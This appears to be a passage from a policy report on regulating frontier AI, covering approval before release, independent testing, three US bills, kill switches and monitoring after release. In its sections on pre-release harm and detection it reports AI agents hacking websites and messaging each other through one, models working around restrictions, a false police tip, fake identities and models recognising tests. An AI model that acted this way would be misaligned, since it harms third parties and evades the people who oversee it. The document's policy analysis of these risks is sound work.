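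A standard that sets a required outcome must also specify how to test for it. If CAISSI set a limit of one failure in 10,000 and left the tests to competing verifiers, the verifier with the easiest tests would pass the most models. CAISSI should set both the limit and the tests, but on its present budget it would struggle to do either well for every major risk.

OpenAI accepts government requirements in at least one area. In a later paper on cyber defence, it calls on governments to require developers, hosts, deployers and users to secure the systems they control.

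Civil society groups want a general rule. In a 16 September letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), 20 organisations called for the government, "not AI companies", to set binding and enforceable safety standards. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies. The groups also called for mandatory independent audits and asked Congress not to override stronger state laws. The letter doesn't rule out private verifiers, so a law based on government-set outcomes could satisfy its first demand, though OpenAI's June proposal would not.

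Within two weeks of the federal draft's release, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it.

California may act sooner. On 18 November, its government published recommendations that the state, "not companies themselves", set baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These standards are still only a recommendation, but according to the same announcement, two state bills on outside checks did become law after all. The governor recently signed SB 813, on independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates the register of AI auditors.

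Some large companies now want government standards too. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes that governments set safety and robustness standards that build on industry practice, while keeping authority over the requirements. Companies understand the technology better than officials do, so their advice is valuable, but governments will need enough staff of their own to recognise when it is self-serving.

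### Flexibility, predictability and loopholes

A rule with a fixed number is predictable, but updating it takes time. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Only the legislature can make those changes. If a new threshold took effect two years after a review began, and efficiency doubled every 16 months, the old threshold would by then be about 2.8 times too high.

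Officials with wide discretion can react faster, but companies then struggle to know what to prepare for. A developer can't design a model to meet a threshold it hasn't seen, and *AISN #79* reports that the White House chose not to publish its testing framework (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Keeping the test questions secret is sensible, but the government could still publish the types of ability it tests and what happens to a model that exceeds the limit.

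Ziosi and colleagues describe the underlying problem as an evidence dilemma, in which a rule that comes too early may entrench a bad policy, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. A legislature could manage this by putting the duties in the statute and letting a regulator change the numbers after public notice. In an emergency, the regulator could act at once, but the change would expire after six months unless it went through the normal procedure.

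Context-dependent rules also give companies a reason to choose labels that avoid stricter requirements. A developer can call a widely used internal system "research", and a chatbot company can call medical advice "wellness". Rules are harder to evade if they depend on facts that a checker can observe, such as whether the system can reach the internet, hold passwords or spend money.

Such rules would also be simpler to write. Five factors with two levels each give 32 combinations, and no regulator could maintain 32 separate rulebooks. A regulator could instead set basic duties for every covered system and add others for particular features. If the hospital later let its chatbot order prescriptions, the chatbot would need logs and human approval for irreversible actions, as the coding agent does. The regulator would not have to decide whether the system still counted as a chatbot.

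## Whether approval before release suits AI

Binding standards don't necessarily give anyone the power to stop a release. A developer that breaks one may pay a fine months later, when millions of people already use the model. People who call for an "FDA for AI" want to require government approval before release.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) call this *approval regulation*, in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before taking a further step, such as releasing a product, and uses the results to decide whether to allow it. *An FDA for AI?* examines what has to be true for approval regulation to work, but takes no position on whether it is a good idea, even for drugs. Carpenter also led the research that linked the FDA's deadlines to later safety problems.

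### Why the test and the veto belong together

Approval before release combines an assessment with the power to block a model, but several existing arrangements have only one of these. Illinois will require audits, but officials can't hold back a model because of a bad one. In June 2026, the US government effectively suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 without testing it first. The EU can order a model off the market, but developers don't need permission to release one.

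A firm will usually settle for less evidence than a regulator would, so the regulator's power to refuse approval makes the firm test more. The regulator can also specify how the firm runs the tests, because it needs the results for its decision. Carpenter and Ezell point out that most of the cost comes from the tests rather than the decision.

The veto also gives firms a long-term reason to behave well. Drug companies make most of their profit from their newest products, so a company that misleads the FDA about one drug puts its future income at risk. This incentive could be stronger for AI developers, who release new models much more often. But it would be weaker if a developer could gain a lot from a model without releasing it, for instance by using it to build the next one.

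### Does AI meet the conditions?

Approval works for drugs partly because of conditions drug regulators can take for granted. Carpenter and Ezell stress that AI could come to meet these conditions even where it doesn't yet.

A regulator needs to know what it is approving, which is harder with an AI model than with a drug. Every patient who takes a drug takes the same molecule. The AI models Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ only in their safeguards, so permission to sell one shouldn't cover the other. Customers then add their own instructions, tools and extra training. After approving a drug, the FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients, but reports about a thousand differently configured copies of a model are much harder to combine.

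A regulator could approve a range of configurations, much as the FDA accepts change control plans for devices. That would work for a product the developer runs on its own computers. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can remove the safeguards, so the regulator would have to judge the model without them.

The regulator also needs to know which firms to watch, and AI meets this condition fairly well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five. Carpenter and Ezell think approval regulation may even depend on an industry having few firms, because each firm needs staff who can keep records and deal with the regulator. Cheaper training could bring in many smaller developers. It could also allow capable models to fall below the computing thresholds that most laws use, as Anthropic's disclosure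 about its 2026 models suggests.

Measuring the risk is harder. Doctors know that drugs can damage the liver, and they have tests that detect the damage and decades of data on what happens next. Some AI risks are becoming similarly measurable. Developers can count how often a safeguard fails, or compare the plans people write with and without a model's help. But nobody knows how often a model will sabotage its developer's research. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risks with known odds from uncertainty, where people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that AI also has dangers that nobody has thought to list. They compare attacks on a model's safeguards to the stress tests that banks ran before 2008, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

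This problem has got worse since the paper came out because some models can recognise when they are being tested, which a drug in a clinical trial can't do. A regulator could probably base a decision about known kinds of misuse on measurements, but a decision about harm from a model acting on its own would rest mostly on the developer's argument.

Officials may also struggle to see what AI firms are doing. A drug trial involves hospitals, ethics committees and patients, so it is hard to hide. An AI developer can train and test a model with its own staff on its own computers. Large training runs use so much computing power that data centre operators might notice them, as Carpenter and Ezell suggest. But an operator who sees that chips are in use can't easily tell whether they are training a model, serving customers or running internal research.

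Finally, the ban on unapproved products has to be enforceable. Pharmacies won't stock an unapproved drug and insurers won't pay for it. A large AI company would find it just as hard to sell an unapproved model to millions of people in secret, but much easier to let 500 of its own engineers use one.

### Harm before release

Failed drugs mostly go unused and hurt nobody, but an unreleased AI model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, as several incidents in 2026 showed.

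The hack of Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal testing is one example. An earlier case became public in September. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents hacked a German website in May and used it as a message board for each other, and that company officials knew for weeks without disclosing it.

Anthropic published its own list in October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* describes unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. The police system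 marked the tip as spam, but the department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

A check at release would have missed both incidents. The hack of Hugging Face happened before release, and the false tip involved Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had been selling since October 2025.

Approval regulation could add to this danger, because it requires more tests. To find out how well a model can hack, testers have to switch off some safeguards and let it try. The attacks by Mythos 5 during a UK government test show the risk. Drug trials can kill people, so regulators require permission before the first human dose. The AI equivalent would be a check on containment before anyone runs a dangerous test.

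The coalition letter that ARI published in September asked for more examination of models before developers deploy them "both internally and externally". That covers more than a check at release, but it may still miss security tests. If a law counts only everyday use by staff as internal deployment, security tests happen before deployment, and the next incident could happen then too. To cover the tests, the law would have to mention them explicitly.

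### A scheme that begins before training

The most detailed constructive proposal starts earlier still. Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, adapts the process that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to certify new types of aircraft. It would apply to any model that a developer plans to train with more than some large amount of computing power:

1. **Before training**, the developer applies for a *training authorization*. It describes the model and the timeline, predicts how the model's abilities will grow, and shows that agreed safety and security measures are in place.
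2. **During training**, which the regulator monitors, the regulator lists the requirements for legal deployment. The developer plans an experiment to meet each one.
3. **After training**, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. **On approval**, the regulator issues a *deployment card* that sets out how the developer may deploy the model and what it must keep doing to make it safe.

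The predictions give the regulator a useful early warning when a developer doesn't understand its model as well as it thought. For example, a developer might expect its model to solve 30 per cent of a set of hacking tasks halfway through training, and find that it solves 60 per cent. There would still be time to strengthen the containment. The list of requirements would also exist before the final results, so the developer couldn't choose its pass mark after seeing the score.

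Salvador supports the comparison by citing the safety record of American commercial aviation, which had only two deaths between 2010 and the report's publication, with more than ten million flights a year. That count excludes the 346 people who died abroad in the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified.

Aircraft engineers also know well how wings and engines fail, so they can write a fairly complete list of requirements. Salvador admits that nobody can yet do this for AI, and lists this among five main challenges, along with designing reliable experiments and preventing unauthorised internal use. The report's most urgent recommendations are to improve evaluations, start specifying the conditions for deployment and find better ways to track computing power. Two years later, evaluations have improved, but models have also become better at detecting when they are being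 tested. Officials still rely mainly on developers to tell them how much computing power a model used.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, there were three serious proposals for federal regulation of frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

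| | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Against what standard | The conditions of a federal licence | No binding federal safety standard | Safety standards that the government sets |
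| At what stage | Before release | Release doesn't depend on approval | Before internal or external deployment |
| How the government blocks a model | It withholds approval | It uses a separate power to stop dangerous models | The Commerce Secretary stops the release |

The sponsors of SAFE released their draft text on 2 December and Schiff announced MONITOR the next day, according to Targeted News Service. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte had already introduced the original version of FRONTIER in July, seven weeks after publishing the broader draft it came from, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Obernolte is still in talks with Trahan but has not formally backed the revised bill.

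MONITOR comes closest to Carpenter and Ezell's definition, because a developer would have to wait for approval. Under SAFE, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, a developer could apparently release a model unless the Commerce Secretary blocked it. SAFE resembles American drug law before 1962, and MONITOR resembles the law since then. An understaffed regulator would delay safe models under MONITOR and fail to block dangerous ones under SAFE.

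SAFE is stricter in most other ways. Its evaluators would work for the government, so developers couldn't reward them with another contract. It would require tests before internal use as well as before release. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would presumably give a company in Hugging Face's position a claim. The government's testing centre could require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research.

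MONITOR would use private verifiers instead, even though Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, praised the idea of truly independent monitors inside AI companies. The licence would then depend on organisations that might have reasons to be lenient. The July version of FRONTIER would at least have had Congress's audit office report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the AI industry, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

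The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, because there are so few frontier labs, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a private market built from scratch. It also warns that an approval requirement is binding only to the extent that the testing centre can keep up with every release. The centre's present budget is too small for the work SAFE assigns to it.

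SAFE would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt models almost immediately, but most of its other measures would begin 18 months after passage. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, developers would not have to meet most of its requirements until September 2028. Hashim and colleagues, who give a starting date only for SAFE, consider this delay its biggest problem. A new regulator needs time to hire people and write standards, but Congress could bring in the simplest duties sooner, such as containment during testing.

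None of the three bills is close to becoming law. Bills that Congress doesn't pass by 3 January 2027 expire, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them in the next Congress. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic, an AI developer, had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

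### The case against approval

While an AI system is under review, patients, programmers and security teams go without a better tool. Economists have made this argument about drugs for decades. In 1973 Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year, though others have disputed how much of the fall it caused.

The trade-off for AI can be written as a simple condition. Review is worth the delay if

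q × D > b × t

where q is the chance that the review prevents a disaster, D is the damage the disaster would do, b is the extra benefit of the new model per month and t is the delay in months. If b is $500 million and t is two, the delay costs $1 billion. To prevent a $100 billion disaster, the review has to have at least a 1 per cent chance of making the difference. In 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at about $16 trillion. For a disaster on that scale, one chance in 16,000 would be enough.

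This shows why people who take engineered pandemics seriously don't consider a two-month delay a strong objection. But q depends on the quality of the tests as well as on the danger. If the tests can't distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one, q is close to zero and the delay achieves nothing. A large enough D can also justify almost any restriction, and Carpenter and Ezell warn against choosing the harshest rule just because someone can imagine a world-ending catastrophe.

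A related objection is that regulators are too slow. A review of Fable 5 that began in June 2026 and took ten months, the FDA's target for standard drug applications, would have ended in April 2027, but Anthropic had released two newer versions by November 2026. A regulator could go faster by reusing evidence from the previous version and testing only what had changed. That is sensible for small updates, but small differences could add up unnoticed, as they did under the 510(k) system.

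Approval could also protect the companies that are already ahead. If a review cost $5 million, that would be 0.025 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion, but half for a start-up with $10 million. The July version of FRONTIER addressed this by covering only developers that spend heavily on AI research. A supporter quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Obernolte's office, said this would let smaller innovators build technology without "unnecessary federal red tape". The exemption would reduce the harm to competition. But if approval works best in an industry with few firms, as Carpenter and Ezell suspect, the regulator may come to prefer the concentration that critics fear.

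NetChoice, a trade group, also said that the audits and data sharing in the draft that preceded FRONTIER could put companies' trade secrets and private records at risk, the Washington Examiner reported. Drug companies give their regulators far more information and still compete, but an AI regulator would become a valuable target for spies and would need security to match.

In the United States, a licensing law would also face a challenge on free speech grounds. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publication. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that export licences for encryption source code were an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the court could decide. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit against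 Character.AI, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. The law is unsettled, and the objection is probably strongest for a developer that wants to publish its model's weights, because that most resembles publishing code.

It is reasonable to worry that an official who can hold back a model for being dangerous might also hold it back for giving answers the president dislikes. A law could reduce that risk by limiting the grounds for refusal to a short list of severe harms, such as help with biological weapons or breaking into computers. It could also include safeguards like those the Supreme Court required for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965): quick decisions, prompt review by a judge, and a requirement that the censor prove the film was unprotected by the First Amendment. The June suspension of Fable 5 shows why developers would want such protections in writing.

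The hardest objection to answer concerns open and foreign models. An American regulator can refuse to approve a Chinese model, but if the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them. The refusal would still stop American cloud companies from hosting the model and American businesses from building on it, but it would not stop a criminal with enough chips to run it. If a regulator holds back an American model and an open model reaches the same ability eight months later, the regulator has delayed public access to that ability by eight months. The delay is worth little unless people use it to patch software or stockpile vaccines. Delaying American developers could also help foreign competitors catch up, which is why some people who favour approval want it to cover only a handful of the most capable models.

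### Approval in stages

Supporters can answer several of these objections by splitting approval into stages. New drugs reach the market in stages, and an AI developer could likewise get permission each time it widens access to a model. It might first show that it can contain the model, then let its own staff use it, then offer it to a few thousand approved customers, and finally sell it to everyone. Companies already do some of this. OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, and Anthropic still restricts Mythos.

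A limited release can reveal rare problems that tests miss. Suppose a model does something harmful once in every million requests. A test with 3,000 requests has only a 0.3 per cent chance of triggering it. But 10,000 customers who each send 20 requests a day produce three million requests in 15 days, which gives a 95 per cent chance that the problem occurs at least once. If monitoring catches only a third of such cases, it takes 45 days to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting one.

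Tracking incidents after release is a good way to learn about harms that do limited damage each time, but not about whether a model will help someone start a pandemic, because even one case is too many. For risks like that, the developer has to make its safety argument before outsiders get access.

### Emergency halts and monitoring after release

A government could also allow releases without prior approval but keep the power to stop a model later. In July 2026, after the hack of Hugging Face, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill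 switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

AI is easier to halt than drugs in one respect. A developer can withdraw a model within minutes if it runs on the developer's own computers, while recalled pills may stay in bathroom cabinets for years. But the developer can't withdraw stolen or published weights, and a hospital that depends on the model would lose access at the same moment as everyone else. The July version of FRONTIER required officials to make a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk before ordering a halt, but let them issue a faster provisional order while they were still investigating. They could also suspend a model's development or internal use.

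SAFE's emergency power is for a "serious and immediate danger", according to Jacobs, quoted in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). A narrow power is harder to abuse, but it can't replace approval before release. A model that makes weapons research a little easier each month may never look like an emergency, and officials can't halt something they haven't heard about.

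That makes fast detection very important. A flaw that causes ten harmful incidents a day will cause about 600 if it takes two months to find, but only ten if it is found in one day. The false police tip took two months to come to light, and the hack of the German website took about four months to become public.

A regulator could require the developer to review random samples of its logs and report the results with the monitor's miss rate. Some business customers don't let developers keep their conversations, so they would need to do some monitoring themselves. If a model's weights are published, there may be no logs that anyone can check.

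Victims are another source, and in the 2026 incidents they weren't the developer's customers. A patient who has a bad reaction usually knows which pill they took, but the owner of a hacked website may not know that the intruder was an AI agent, let alone whose. A regulator could run a reporting line for website owners and security firms, and require developers to help trace suspicious activity back to a model. It could also require agents to identify themselves when they visit a site, which would help with ordinary mistakes but less with a model that is trying to hide. Irwin notes that the UK institute reported an Anthropic model taking on "multiple fake identities".

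Companies also tend not to keep their promises to monitor a product once it is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to study the drugs further, or 31 per cent. An AI regulator could avoid this by making approval temporary. A developer might get permission for six months, renewable only if it delivers its monitoring results and has reported its incidents on time. Since most frontier models are out of date within a year, the regulator could instead penalise a developer that fails to do this by moving its next model back in the queue for approval.
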